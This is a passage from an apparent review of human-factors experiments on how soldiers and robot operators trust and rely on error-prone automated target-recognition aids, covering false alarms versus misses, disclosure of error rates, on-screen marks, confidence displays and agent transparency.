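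Chen and Terrence were more interested in which participants each type of error harmed. Before the missions, participants filled in a questionnaire on attentional control, with items such as "I can quickly switch from one task to another." They concluded that false alarms did more harm to people who rated their attentional control highly, while misses did more harm to people who rated it low.

The part of the claim about low attentional control has decent support. Averaged over the three missions, these participants found 73% of the enemies with the false-alarm-prone aid and 50% with the miss-prone one. Participants with high attentional control did about equally well with both aids, finding 60% and 62% respectively.

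The difference is larger in the published analysis because that analysis also split participants by spatial ability, producing eight subgroups, two of which contained only one person. The test appears to give every subgroup equal weight. If so, one participant who did very well with the miss-prone aid counted as much as the other four in that group combined, which raises the group's average from 62% to 70%. Adjusting for spatial ability is reasonable, since it clearly affected performance, but here it makes the result depend heavily on one student. The team also reported the supporting result on civilians as significant at the 5% level, but the printed test statistic corresponds to a probability of about 8%. The matching result on the robot task is narrowly significant at the 5% level.

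The team's explanation was that people with low attentional control over-relied on the miss-prone aid, and did so more as the robot task got harder. Their detection rate fell from 60% when they only watched the video to 40% when they drove the robot, though the team acknowledged that the sample was too small to confirm the trend. But even at 40% they found twice as many enemies as the aid cued, so they can't simply have been waiting for cues. They may instead have been overwhelmed. The experiment had no unaided group, which would have helped to separate these explanations. Trust scores don't help either, because the two attentional-control groups trusted the aid about equally.

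False alarms may also have made people rely less on the belt. In the earlier experiment with perfect cues, 65% of participants said they relied mainly on touch and 15% mainly on sight. With unreliable cues, the figures were 41% and 36%. In both experiments, people with lower spatial ability tended to prefer the visual display. Chen and Terrence thought this could hurt their performance, because looking at the display takes their eyes off the scene. Everyone in the third experiment received both kinds of cue, so it can't show which works better.

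The aid monitored the area around the vehicle, and the participant had to search the robot's video unaided. This is the reverse of what an operator searching for insurgents with a robot would need. The percentages therefore probably don't apply to that operator, although the general problem of dividing attention does.

### Driving the robot or letting it drive

Driving leaves less attention for catching the aid's errors. The 2008 reconnaissance experiment, a companion study from the same laboratory, measured this effect by comparing a self-driving robot with one that participants steered by joystick, but it did not vary the aid's errors.

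Chen and colleagues paused the simulation at intervals, blacked out the screen and gave participants 12 seconds to answer a question about the situation. Participants answered significantly better when the robot drove itself. Driving the robot also raised the average workload score from about 51 to 59. The aid lowered the score by about 6 points for people with a self-driving robot, but by only about 2 points for people who were driving.

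Between checkpoints, where participants had to spot enemies themselves, those with high attentional control did better when driving the robot remotely, and those with low attentional control did better when it drove itself. Steering may help people who can spare the attention because it forces them to watch the video. If so, an aid's misses would be especially dangerous for an overloaded driver. The gunner experiment offers some support for this, since participants found fewer of the robot's targets with the miss-prone aid when they drove the robot, but more when they examined images instead.

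An operator may also manage several robots. In *Effects Of Unreliable Automation And Individual Differences On Supervisory Control*, Chen, Barnes and Kenny (2011) simulated a team of four ground robots with a software agent that recommended changes to their routes. The agent was 60% or 90% reliable and prone to either false alarms or misses. The type of error affected target detection, route editing and awareness of the situation, all of which required participants to scan the screen.

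### Searching for bombs, and being wrong about boxes

A year after the insurgent search experiment, the same group used the same simulator to test whether an aid's mistakes about harmless objects (false alarms) matter as much as its mistakes about dangerous ones (misses).

The 68 participants, aged 18 to 52, watched video from a simulated drone that followed a fixed route for 20 minutes. The route contained improvised bombs and similar-looking harmless boxes. An aid marked both on a map. Whenever the drone stopped, participants had to report a bomb, a box or neither, and they immediately learned whether they were right. The aid was wrong 15% of the time, and each group of 17 participants saw only one kind of error.

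| | Missed bombs | Missed boxes | False bombs | False boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs on the route | 10 | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Boxes on the route | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Agreement with the aid | 87% | 88% | 86% | 77% |
| Bombs found | 72% | 81% | 78% | 53% |
| Harmless things called bombs | 1.0% | 1.6% | 0.9% | 4.8% |

Trust did not differ significantly between the groups, although the team had predicted that false bomb alarms would damage trust and reliance the most. The big effect came when the aid marked a harmless box where there was none, the error that should have mattered least. People who experienced this error agreed with the aid less and found only about half of the bombs.

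The aid in that group marked all ten bombs correctly, so anyone who believed every bomb icon would have found them all. Participants found about five because they rejected many correct labels, which is disuse.

The team suggested that errors irrelevant to the main task can still hurt performance on it. Participants may have stopped trusting the aid's map altogether after seeing it mark boxes that weren't there, but false bomb icons should then have had the same effect, and they didn't. The participants shown false boxes seem to have been worse at telling bombs from everything else, not just more cautious about reporting bombs, since they also called more harmless things bombs.

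Differences between the routes might partly explain the drop. To create the false alarms, the team removed three real objects, so the numbers of bombs and boxes differed between groups. The false-box group was the only one with seven boxes, and bombs made up 59% of the objects on its route, compared with 41% for the false-bomb group and 50% for the other two. A higher share of bombs should, if anything, make people readier to report one, so that difference alone probably doesn't explain the drop. But because the route and the error changed together, the experiment can't fully separate their effects. A better design would have kept the objects fixed and placed the false icons at spots that were empty in every group.

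Participants whose aid missed bombs put its reliability at 51%, far below the true 85%. The estimate was 73% in the missed-box group and 71% in the false-bomb group. Yet the missed-bomb group agreed with the aid about as often as those groups did. The paper's discussion contradicts itself about which group thought the aid least reliable. It correctly identifies the missed-bomb group at one point, later says it was the false-box group, and reverses itself again in the next sentence. The reported results do not support the claim that false boxes made people think the aid was unreliable.

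The sample was larger than in 2015, and the drop in bombs found is too large to attribute to chance. But the experiment should be repeated with matched routes before anyone redesigns an aid around this result. Participants also judged objects seen from the air and got instant feedback on every decision, whereas a ground-robot operator who reports a man as an insurgent may never learn whether he was one.

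### Obvious mistakes

How easy an aid's error is to spot may matter more than whether it is a miss or a false alarm. In two earlier target-detection experiments, researchers varied whether an aid failed on easy images or only on difficult ones. People who saw it fail on easy images trusted it less. They also disagreed with it more on the difficult images, where they had the most to gain from its help, and they performed worse overall. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

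A ground-robot operator could easily make the same mistake. If the aid labels a lamp post "insurgent", the operator may well decide that the aid is useless and then overrule it on a figure in deep shade, which it can identify better than the operator can. Software can easily be good at identifying figures in shade but bad at ruling out lamp posts, because the two tasks require different abilities.

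False alarms are often easier to notice than misses. When the aid flags a plumber carrying a pipe, the operator looks and sees the mistake. When it misses a man with a rifle, the screen shows no alert. Dixon and colleagues suggested this as one reason false alarms did more harm than misses in their experiment.

Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, compared the effects of false alarms and misses when both are equally noticeable. Their 68 participants monitored simulated drones with a collision-avoidance aid. According to *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, a 2025 talk by team member Yamani, the aid was either perfect or 70% reliable, and the errors of the less reliable aid were all false alarms, all misses or a mixture.

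False alarms and misses lowered trust by similar amounts but changed behaviour in different ways. Participants complied with alerts more often when the aid was prone to misses, and relied on its silence more often when it was prone to false alarms. This pattern is sensible, and it fits the older account better than the gauge experiment does. Yamani reported that trust explained the effect of errors on compliance but not on reliance, and that trust grew during the experiment only with the perfect aid. He also called error rates of around 30% unrealistically high for this kind of automation, though they are less unrealistic for software that has to recognise an insurgent.

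If operators lose trust mainly because of the errors they notice, they might come to trust a miss-prone aid far too much, since they could patrol for weeks without seeing it make a mistake. *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid*, which used a simulated farm vehicle, found that trust and estimates of reliability were also lower when errors were more recent. One wrong label just before an ambush might therefore affect trust more than many correct labels the day before.

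Jackson (2026), in *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, found that an unreliable drone made people trust and use a perfectly reliable one less, a pull-down effect like the one in the fighter-pilot experiment. The false-box result would be easier to believe if something similar happens between two kinds of label from the same aid.

### Which error does more harm?

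The experiments gave conflicting results on whether false alarms or misses are worse. False alarms were clearly worse in the gauge task. In the gunner task, misses were worse for people with low attentional control, but false alarms may have been slightly worse for everyone else. In the bomb search, false alarms about something harmless were the worst error, while false alarms about bombs were not measurably worse than misses.

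Results on trust also conflict. Zhao, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues (2019), in *Error Type, Risk, Performance, and Trust*, cite an experiment in which false alarms lowered trust more than misses did. For their own driving experiment, they predicted that misses would lower trust more, reasoning that a missed obstacle can cause a crash while a false alarm is a nuisance. Jackson and colleagues found no difference in trust between the two types of error once they were equally noticeable, and the experiments on easy and difficult images also found no difference.

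Some of the disagreement comes from differences in what the operator has to do without the aid. If there is only one gauge to read, a missing alert does little harm and a false one interrupts the operator. But when enemies could be anywhere around a vehicle, an alert saves the operator a search, so even an aid with many false alarms can be useful. Operating a ground robot on a street is closer to the gunner's situation, especially if the operator is also driving. That is a reason to tolerate more false alarms than the gauge experiment would suggest, provided that operators actually check the alerts.

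But all of this depends on the base rate, and in both the gauge and the gunner experiments, half of the scored events were targets. The false-alarm-prone aids caught every target and raised an alarm on 80% of the other events. In the market from the first section, with 5 insurgents among 100 people, an aid with those rates would flag 81 people, 76 of them innocent, and be 24% reliable. The miss-prone aids caught 20% of the targets and raised no false alarms. There, such an aid would find one insurgent, miss four and be 96% reliable.

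Neither aid is useful to the patrol. If an army tested both on a range where half of the figures were hostile, it would record the same 60% for each. It therefore needs to measure the rates of false alarms and missed targets separately, then recalculate the result using the proportion of hostile people on the streets where the robot will work.

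## Telling the operator how often the aid is wrong

An army that has measured how often its aid raises false alarms and misses targets can give its operators the figures. This seems likely to help, because people judge an aid's reliability badly on their own. In the bomb search, one group estimated that an 85% reliable aid was only 51% reliable. Canadian researchers have tested the effect of giving people such figures, using one aid for riflemen and another for people searching sonar images. Participants who knew the figures usually used the aid differently, but it is less clear that they made better decisions.

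### An aid that recognises only friends

Friendly fire caused an estimated 10 to 15% of Allied casualties in the two world wars, according to *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments* (Bryant and Smith, 2009). One proposed remedy is a rifle-mounted device that checks whether someone is a friend before a soldier shoots. The soldier aims at the person, and the device sends out a laser signal. If the person wears a working transponder on the helmet, the transponder decodes the signal and replies, which identifies a friend. The aid shows "unknown" for enemies and civilians, who carry no transponder, and for friends whose transponders have failed.

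How worrying an "unknown" is depends on who else is around. Write *E*, *C* and *F* for the numbers of enemies, civilians and friends in view, and *q* for the share of friends whose transponders fail:

P(enemy, given "unknown") = *E* / (*E* + *C* + *q* × *F*)

Suppose an exercise has 50 enemies, 50 friends and no civilians, and a fifth of the friends' transponders fail. The aid shows "unknown" for 60 people, and 50 of them (83%) are enemies. If half of the transponders fail, the figure drops to 67%. In a market with 5 insurgents, 20 friendly soldiers and 75 civilians, and a fifth of the transponders failing, the aid shows "unknown" for 84 people, of whom 5 (6%) are insurgents. A soldier who learned in the exercise that "unknown" usually means "enemy" would be dangerous in the market.

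In *Combat Identification (15au)*, Bryant (2009) summarised three experiments on such aids by a team from the University of Toronto and Canada's defence research agency. In the first (Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, 2009), participants decided whether to shoot at simulated figures. The researchers tested whether telling people how reliable the aid's feedback was would lead them to trust it and rely on it appropriately.

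The team had a better measure of reliance than the agreement counts in the 2015 insurgent search. They recorded how often each participant shot enemies (hits) and friends (false alarms). They used those two rates to calculate sensitivity (how well the participant told enemies from friends) and response bias (how ready the participant was to shoot at all). An experimenter who knows the share of enemies and how serious each kind of error is can work out the best response bias for a given aid. The gap between that and the participant's own bias shows over-reliance or under-reliance.

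In the exercise above, with 50 enemies and 10 friends among the "unknowns" and equal costs for both errors, the threshold formula for flagging people gives 10 / 50 = 0.2. The participant should shoot even when the figure looks somewhat more like a friend than an enemy. If half of the transponders are broken, there are 25 friends among the "unknowns" and the threshold rises to 25 / 50 = 0.5, so the participant should want more evidence. A participant who stays as ready to shoot as before is relying too much on the "unknown" label.

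Participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability. Telling them the true figure led to appropriate trust and reliance, which is the best evidence for disclosure in any of these experiments. Participants who believed the aid was more reliable tended to trust it more, and those who trusted it more tended to rely on it more. Belief and reliance were not strongly correlated, and the team concluded that belief affects reliance through trust. The correlations are consistent with this, since if belief correlated with trust at 0.5, and trust with reliance at 0.5, this path would produce a correlation of only 0.25 between belief and reliance. But correlations can't show which came first, and the US Army's aviators showed no measurable link between trust and reliance.

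In the second experiment, the team changed how participants activated the aid and what form its feedback took, because simulated aids differ from real prototypes in both respects. The changes affected trust but generally not reliance. The team also decided that an aid that the soldier has to trigger must acknowledge the request. Otherwise, a soldier who sees no response can't tell whether the person has no transponder or the aid never sent the signal.

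The third experiment compared ways of displaying reliability during the task, including a graphic that dimmed and broke up as reliability fell and a continuous bar. The team also varied whether the reliability appeared together with the identification or separately. Participants told friends from enemies better with the dimming graphic. They relied on the aid more appropriately when one display combined both pieces of information, possibly because separate displays make it easy to read the identification and skip the reliability.

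### Which way the aid leans

Later Canadian work dealt with software that detects people in a rifle's sight and draws a yellow box around them. Motherboard described the laboratory, where a soldier stands surrounded by screens and looks down a modified rifle with a display in its sight. The box means only that the software has detected someone, but if the software detects enemies more easily than friends, the box is also a clue that the person is an enemy.

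Suppose the aid boxes 90% of enemies and 60% of friends, and there are 50 of each. It boxes 45 enemies and 30 friends, so 60% of the people with boxes are enemies. Of the 25 people without boxes, 5 are enemies, or 20%. A soldier can use this information if he or she knows that the aid leans toward boxing people, but will otherwise waste it or have to discover it by trial and error.

*Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System* reported a test of such aids with 28 soldiers, in simulated daylight and at night. The aid was biased towards detecting enemies, biased towards detecting friends, or unbiased. Soldiers detected more targets with it, especially at night, and were better at telling friend from enemy when the aid had drawn a box around the target. How readily they called a boxed target an enemy shifted with the aid's bias, but by less than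 it should have. Psychologists call this "sluggish beta", and it appears in many tasks that require people to adjust a threshold.

The researchers suggested that telling soldiers about the aid's bias might help. Hollands, who worked on the project, later told Motherboard that informed participants were more likely to identify targets in line with that bias, and that detection was much better with the aid whichever way it was biased. Jamieson concluded that such an aid "doesn't have to be perfect" as long as soldiers understand its limits and a human pulls the trigger.

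That seems right for finding people in the dark, but the evidence is weaker for deciding who they are. A soldier who learns that the aid mostly boxes enemies will shoot more of the boxed enemies, but also more of the boxed friends. This is an improvement only if the soldier's willingness to shoot changes by the right amount, and following the aid's tendency to box enemies more closely isn't proof that it has.

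Other Canadian experiments show that information can easily change people's willingness to shoot without improving their ability to identify targets. Bryant described one in which 28 army reservists patrolled a simulated village and met 48 figures. Before some of the encounters, they read a warning of a general threat in the area. They then reported more figures as hostile, but they did not find significantly more real enemies, and they misidentified slightly more friends and neutrals.

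Bryant and Smith had participants shoot at simulated enemies, and made the features that distinguished friends from enemies less reliable. Two accounts of the results conflict. In a July 2009 summary, Bryant wrote that participants shot more friends when a friend might have a feature normally found on enemies. According to the full report from November, false alarms (shots at friends) did not change. Participants became much more reluctant to shoot, so they hit fewer enemies, but their ability to tell friends from enemies stayed the same. The full report is probably the better guide because it gives the detailed analysis.

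A warning that the software often labels civilians "insurgent" could have the same effect, simply leading the operator to report fewer people, including fewer insurgents. To find out whether a warning helps, researchers have to measure sensitivity as well as willingness to report, as the sonar experiment did.

### Stating the false-alarm rate to people searching for mines

Knocton and colleagues recruited 70 people at Dalhousie University in Canada, with an average age of 20. The participants looked at sonar images of the sea floor, half of which contained a mine that the team had added digitally. They clicked on the mine or on a box marked "NO MINE". The aid drew a rectangle around anything it took for a mine. Everyone worked with two settings of the aid, for 100 images each:

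| | Fewer false alarms | More false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Mines marked | 39 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| False alarms | 6 of 50 | 12 of 50 |
| Reliability | 83% | 83% |
| Mines among marked images | 39 of 45 (87%) | 45 of 57 (79%) |
| Mines among unmarked images | 11 of 55 (20%) | 5 of 43 (12%) |

Half of the participants heard the false-alarm rate before each set of images. They trusted the aid more than the others did, but the difference was barely significant. Neither group trusted one setting significantly more than the other.

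Telling people how often the aid was wrong also made their behaviour steadier across its two settings. On the scale for response bias, zero is neutral and a positive score means reluctance to report a mine. Uninformed participants scored 1.12 with the low false-alarm setting and 1.01 with the high one, so they reported mines more readily when the aid did. Informed participants scored 1.12 and 1.09, which was not a significant difference.

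A steadier score is not obviously better here. Half of the images contained a mine, so if both kinds of error counted equally towards the participants' bonus, the best score would have been close to zero. In that case, everyone was too reluctant to report mines, and the uninformed group became slightly less reluctant when it followed the aid.

Disclosure had no effect on how well people detected mines, and the aid itself barely helped. Participants answered 70% correctly in their first unaided block and 84% in a later one, compared with 81% and 82% with the aid's two settings. They were significantly less sensitive with the high false-alarm setting than in the later unaided block, and less confident in their own ability.

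The aid was right 83% of the time, and practised participants were right 84% of the time without it. If their mistakes had been independent, the standard signal detection model predicts that a good combination of the two would have been right more than 90% of the time. Participants got none of that gain. This may be partly because the aid and the participants made mistakes on the same images. People may also not have known how much weight to give the aid's rectangle relative to their own impression, and they can't learn that from a false-alarm rate.

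The wording of the briefing may have made this harder. Informed participants heard that the aid would raise a false alarm on 24% or 12% of the trials, but those were percentages of the images without a mine. The correct figures for all trials were 12% and 6%. If the printed script lists its alternatives in a consistent order, participants also heard that the setting with more false alarms might detect fewer mines, when it detected more. The experiment is therefore a weak test of accurate disclosure, but a realistic example of how a briefing can go wrong. A soldier would probably misread "a 24% false-alarm rate" as meaning that 24% of the alarms are false. With this aid the actual figure was 21%, which is close only because half of the images contained a mine.

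### Boxes, glows and arrows

An operator sees the aid's marks far more often than any briefing, so the design of the marks could matter more. Designers worry that a bright box will draw attention away from everything outside it. Radiologists have this problem with software that marks suspicious areas on a scan, and some stop searching too early.

*Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* tested a softer alternative. The team analysed data from 40 male, active-duty American soldiers who guarded a virtual checkpoint while wearing virtual-reality headsets. In each encounter, a soldier in camouflage approached from 50 or 100 metres away, and the participant had to decide whether to shoot him or let him pass. Friends and enemies wore different camouflage patterns, which the team blended to make some uniforms ambiguous.

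The soldiers completed 24 encounters with a yellow box around the approaching man, 24 with a soft yellow glow and 24 with no marking. About ten civilians were in view at any time, and the aid wrongly marked about a third of them, so only one mark in four or five was on the approaching man. The marks did not show whether he was a friend or an enemy.

Neither marking clearly changed how many mistakes the soldiers made. They misjudged 7% of the men in unblended uniforms, 12% of those in a 65% blend and 50% of those in a 51% blend, where they were guessing. They mistook 31% of friends for enemies and 15% of enemies for friends. They also had to report any civilian who appeared in a nearby window, sometimes well off to the side. The markings had little effect on this task either, or on how quickly soldiers found the approaching man. The only visible difference was that soldiers liked using the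 glow less.

False marks on civilians can be harmful, but this simulation made them easy to dismiss. Civilians weren't wearing camouflage, so the soldiers could spot a false mark at a glance, and the team had told them to dismiss such marks. The approaching man was also easy to find without help because he walked down an open corridor. A ground-robot operator looking for insurgents has neither advantage, since a wrongly marked civilian may look just like the target.

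When the target is hard to find, the type of marking matters much more. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, asked 56 people to find one of 48 objects in a room. They had seen a picture of the object and wore an augmented-reality headset, which displays graphics over the wearer's view of the room. Some searches were unaided. In others, the headset showed an arrow pointing at the object, a small map with its location, or a picture of it.

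The team started from a simple model of search. If people inspect objects one at a time, they find the target on average halfway through:

search time = *a* + *n* × *T* / 2

Here *n* is the number of other objects, *T* is the time needed to reject one of them, and *a* is the time needed to confirm the target and respond. A correct arrow shortens this to *a* + *T*, because the user has only one object to inspect. A map takes longer, since the user must work out where a point on the map is in the room. With a picture, the user still has to search, although a distinctive colour or size can rule out some objects.

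In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, in which cues were always right, the arrow saved about 5 seconds, the map 4 and the picture 1. In the later experiment, one group's cue pointed to the wrong object on 17% of trials. The arrow and the map again helped more than the picture overall. But when the cue was wrong, people with the most effective cue were more likely to follow it without looking carefully.

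Warden and colleagues had expected this partly because of an older study in which soldiers used an aid that was 85% reliable. Compared with a hand-held display, an arrow in a headset helped the soldiers more when it was correct and misled them more when it pointed at a non-target. The arrow also made them less likely to detect more dangerous targets that it didn't mark. *Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness*, a thesis from Flinders University, made the general point that when an aid marks only some targets, the user has to search for both marked and unmarked ones, and making the first search easier can make the second worse.

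People could check each cue and still keep most of the time savings. In the earlier experiment, *a* was about 4.6 seconds and *T* about 0.33 seconds, and unaided searches took about 10 seconds while cued ones took about 5. Someone who inspected each cued object, and started a full search on the 17% of trials when the cue was wrong, would take about 6 seconds on average. Rejecting a close lookalike would take longer than the model allows, but the saving would still be large. This is a strong argument for an easy-to-follow mark, provided that the operator habitually checks it.

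Monfort, who worked with the US Army's night-vision laboratory, found that unreliable augmented-reality cues hurt different parts of performance depending on the type of error the system made. A designer who tests a new mark only with false alarms could therefore miss the harm it does when the aid overlooks someone.

### Showing how sure the aid is

A single error rate covers every label, but the software's confidence usually varies from person to person. If the screen showed that confidence, the operator could spend more time on doubtful labels. Gardony, Whitig and Okano tested this idea in a revised version of the checkpoint simulation (*Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, 2024). Thirty-six soldiers took part, and the team analysed data from 29 after excluding those who were drowsy, felt unwell or had other problems.

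This time the approaching man always had a box around him. One condition had only the box. The others added a threat estimate above it, from "100% friendly" to "100% enemy", shown as either a partly filled bar or a row of ten dots. The estimate changed ten times a second, so an uncertain one visibly jumped around, and it became more accurate as the man got closer. He started either 50 or 75 metres away. The team expected both displays to improve accuracy and the dots to work best, because people tend to understand "8 out of 10" better than a percentage.

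Neither display clearly reduced errors overall. What changed was the kind of mistake soldiers made about distant men in unblended uniforms. The table gives the estimated share of wrong answers:

| Starting distance and answer | Box alone | With bar | With dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 metres, "enemy" | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| 50 metres, "friend" | 34% | 27% | 28% |
| 75 metres, "enemy" | 18% | 39% | 33% |
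| 75 metres, "friend" | 38% | 39% | 37% |

With the box alone, soldiers were cautious about calling anyone an enemy, and were usually right when they did. With a threat estimate, they were no longer cautious about distant men. Gardony and colleagues concluded that soldiers trust the estimate more when they can't see the target well. But when soldiers decided that a distant man was an enemy, they were wrong about twice as often with the estimate as without it.

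The evidence for this doubling is weak. The 95% intervals are 6 to 34% for the box alone and 20 to 47% for the dots, so they overlap a lot. The interval printed for the bar, 1 to 22%, must be a misprint because it doesn't contain the estimate of 39%. A programming error also delayed the distant targets by about a second. The possible effect still deserves a larger experiment, because a display meant to convey uncertainty should not make people more willing to shoot at someone they can barely see.

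The speed of the soldiers' responses may explain the result. The team had added points and a small chance that the enemy would shoot first, and the average response time fell from 15.7 seconds in the earlier simulation to 3.3 seconds. A man who started 75 metres away had not come much closer by then, so the soldiers were acting on the estimate while it was still close to its least accurate. Gardony and colleagues don't report how accurate it was then, so it is hard to say whether following it was unreasonable.

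Hurrying probably increased errors far more than any display could reduce them. Errors on unblended uniforms were 7% in the first simulation and 27% in this one. The paper reports no results for the window task, so it doesn't show whether watching a jumping bar made soldiers overlook more of the civilians outside the box.

A simpler display marks doubtful labels with a colour. Harris, Capiola and colleagues used one with 130 online participants in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*. Software labelled 15 pictures at a time as cats or dogs, and participants had 18 seconds to correct its mistakes. Labels with at least 80% confidence had a green border, and the rest had a yellow one. Five labels in each round were wrong, all with yellow borders. Checking only those five gave a participant 3.6 seconds per picture, compared with 1.2 seconds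 for checking all 15.

Half of the participants saw wrong labels on cats and dogs, and the others saw them on squirrels and other animals that the software had never been trained to recognise. The second group felt they understood the software better and made corrections faster, but they corrected fewer of the errors. Both groups were equally willing to rely on the software.

Harris and colleagues did not include a group without coloured borders, but they cite an earlier comparison by some of the same researchers. In it, people made better and faster decisions with software that reported low confidence on its errors than with software that reported high confidence in everything. A confidence display can help if it is accurate. An insurgent is much harder to identify than a squirrel, though, so an operator who sees a yellow border may know the label is doubtful but be unable to correct it.

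Researchers have also tried to correct users' trust instead of changing the display. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice (2025)*, participants received feedback on how well calibrated their trust was, but this did not help them use the automation more accurately.

### Choices for a robot operator's screen

None of these experiments used video from a ground robot, so designers have to apply their results with some care. The evidence is strongest for showing the aid's confidence next to the label instead of in a separate panel. The Canadian rifle experiment tested this directly and found that participants relied on the aid more appropriately. The evidence is mixed on whether graded confidence works better than a single alarm. A graphic that dimmed as reliability fell helped the riflemen, but a moving bar and a row of dots did not make the checkpoint soldiers more accurate. A moving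 display may also take too long to read for someone who decides in three seconds. Two or three fixed levels would be easier to read, but none of these studies compared them with a continuous scale for identifying people.

Advice to use dots or frequencies instead of percentages comes mostly from research on weather and medical risk. In the only military test covered here, the dots had no clear advantage over the bar, and none of the experiments compared either with a printed number. Whatever the format, briefers should tell operators what the percentage is a percentage of. "About one in three of the people it flags in this market is an insurgent" would be more useful to an operator than a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, because the operator would need Bayes' rule to work out that figure from them. This claim rests on arithmetic, and the sonar experiment did not test such a sentence.

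A box drawn on the video saves the operator from having to match a map to the camera picture, as participants in the 2015 insurgent search did, which is harder when the robot turns. The arrow and map results from the headset search support putting the mark in the picture when the operator is short of time, but they also suggest that operators will follow a wrong mark more readily in the picture than on a map. The comparison of boxes and glows gives no reason to prefer a subtle mark. Nobody compared boxes on a robot's video with icons on its map.

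The aid can also draw a box around a person without classifying them, which shows the operator where to look but leaves open who the person is. This would preserve the aid's best-supported benefit, finding people, especially at night. The 28 soldiers in the Canadian detection experiment saw boxes of this kind, but even these influenced their judgment when the aid was biased towards enemies.

The operator could also be made to judge before the label appears. A label already on the screen may pull the operator's judgment towards it, making the second look less independent. The West Point cadets answered before they saw the advice, but so did everyone else in that experiment, so it can't show whether the order matters. None of these studies tested this directly with robot operators.

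Hiding the flag from the operator would also take more time. If the screen showed only flagged people, the operator would soon guess that each one had been flagged, so the screen would have to include unflagged people too. In the market, adding 14 of them would double the checking time to 14 minutes. An army might accept that delay before using a report to choose whom to shoot, but it is unlikely to accept it for every person on a street.

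### Where the stated rate stops applying

In all the experiments on disclosing the error rate, the researchers knew the rate in advance because they controlled the aid's errors. A soldier would have to rely on a figure from an earlier test, which is accurate only when the light, distances, clothing and people match those in the test. When they don't, an operator given a figure may be worse off than one given none, because the figure is a reason to doubt what the video shows. None of the experiments gave participants a figure that no longer applied, so it is unknown how quickly people would stop relying on one.

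A confidence display doesn't solve this problem by itself. Harris and colleagues explain that ordinary classification software assigns everything to one of the categories it has learned, often with high confidence even when none of them fits. If the training pictures included rifles and farm tools but no camera tripods, the software could confidently label a journalist with a tripod an "insurgent". In an unfamiliar town, the general error rate and the confidence shown on the screen could then both be wrong at once. Software that detects unfamiliar inputs can reduce the risk, but its developers must test that ability too.

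Armies may not be able to give operators a good estimate of how often an aid is wrong. Jamieson told Motherboard that developers don't want to reveal how reliable their systems are, because the information is sensitive. His group therefore studied how good an aid would need to be instead of testing a real one. Hollands said field trials with real weapons and algorithms would follow.

An army could measure the error rates again wherever it sends the robot, but the false-alarm rate is easier to measure than the hit rate. To estimate a rate of about 90% to within 5 percentage points, a tester needs roughly 140 cases. For false alarms, a patrol could probably gather 140 people known not to be insurgents in a day or two, using local staff and volunteers. Measuring the hit rate requires 140 confirmed insurgents. If 5% of passers-by are insurgents, the robot would have to film about 2,800 people,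 and someone would have to establish for certain who each of them was. The hit rate on an operator's briefing card will therefore almost always come from tests with actors on a test range.

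## Showing the operator the robot's reasons

Even an operator who knows how often the aid is wrong must decide whether it is right about a particular man, and it would help to know why the aid flagged him. If the screen showed that the aid based its label on a long object under his arm, the operator could look at the object and see that it was a pipe. In experiments, people who see an aid's reasons often use its advice better. It is less clear that they get better at rejecting wrong advice, and this seems to depend on whether they can check the reasons independently.

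### Three levels of transparency

Transparency is interface information about what an aid or robot is doing, why, and how sure it is. The US Army Research Laboratory sorts this information with a model from 2014, which Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, describe. The model borrows its three levels from a standard account of how people keep track of a situation: they notice what is around them, understand what it means, and work out what will happen next. Here is what each level might put on the screen while a robot patrols the market:

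| Level | Question | On the screen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is the robot doing? | Driving to checkpoint 3 by the north road. Battery 60%. Man at the fountain labelled "insurgent". |
| 2 | Why? | South road avoided because of a reported roadblock. Label based on a long object under the man's coat. |
| 3 | What is likely to happen, and how sure is that? | Arrival in 6 minutes with 45% battery. Roadblock report unconfirmed. About one in three such labels is right in this market. |

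Each level adds to the one before. The confidence displays discussed earlier belong to level 3. The model specifies what kind of information to show, but not how much or in what format, so a level 2 display could be a box around the man's coat or a paragraph of text. This makes experiments on "more transparency" hard to compare.

### Watching a ground robot

Boyce and colleagues tested the model with 45 American college students in three groups of 15. The students watched a map on which a ground robot moved along a fixed route with a squad of soldiers. One group saw only the robot's status, shown as green, yellow or red icons for its sensors, battery, mechanical condition and communications. The second group also saw coloured zones on the map for shelling, radio jamming and difficult terrain, which explained why the robot's status changed. The third group saw all of this plus a forecast,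 with a second set of icons for the robot's expected condition at the end of the route and fainter shading for uncertain zones.

| | Status only | Status and reasons | Status, reasons and forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension score | 78% | 78% | 76% |
| Trust before the task (maximum 77) | 54.6 | 57.2 | 61.5 |
| Trust after the task | 52.7 | 60.7 | 60.1 |
| Workload (maximum 100) | 38 | 37 | 41 |

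The comprehension scores cover four questions that every group could answer from its display, such as which of the robot's resources had last dropped. The team reported a significant overall difference between the groups on these questions, but no single comparison was significant and the averages are nearly identical. Students who saw the robot's reasons did far better when asked why a resource had dropped (86%, against 31% with status only). The team recognised that this comparison was unfair because the status-only display did not contain the answer.

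The forecast didn't help, but it had little chance to, because none of the experiment's eight questions asked the students to predict anything. The team asked the 15 students who had the forecast which parts of the display they had found useful. Twelve named the current-status icons, and none named the forecast icons or the uncertainty shading.

Trust rose only in the group shown both status and reasons, by 3.5 points. The difference between the groups' changes was narrowly significant, but a second trust questionnaire showed nothing similar. Workload did not differ significantly. The experiment can't show whether the extra information would distract operators from watching video or finding targets, because the students did neither. Boyce and colleagues suggest treating it as a pilot study, which seems right.

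### RoboLeader's detours

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments on the same simulator as the insurgent search, each with 60 participants who were students or local residents in Florida. Each participant supervised a convoy of their own crewed vehicle, a drone and a ground robot. When the convoy approached a hazard, a software agent called RoboLeader proposed a detour, and the participant accepted or rejected it. Participants also watched the vehicles' cameras for hostile people and answered questions from a commander.

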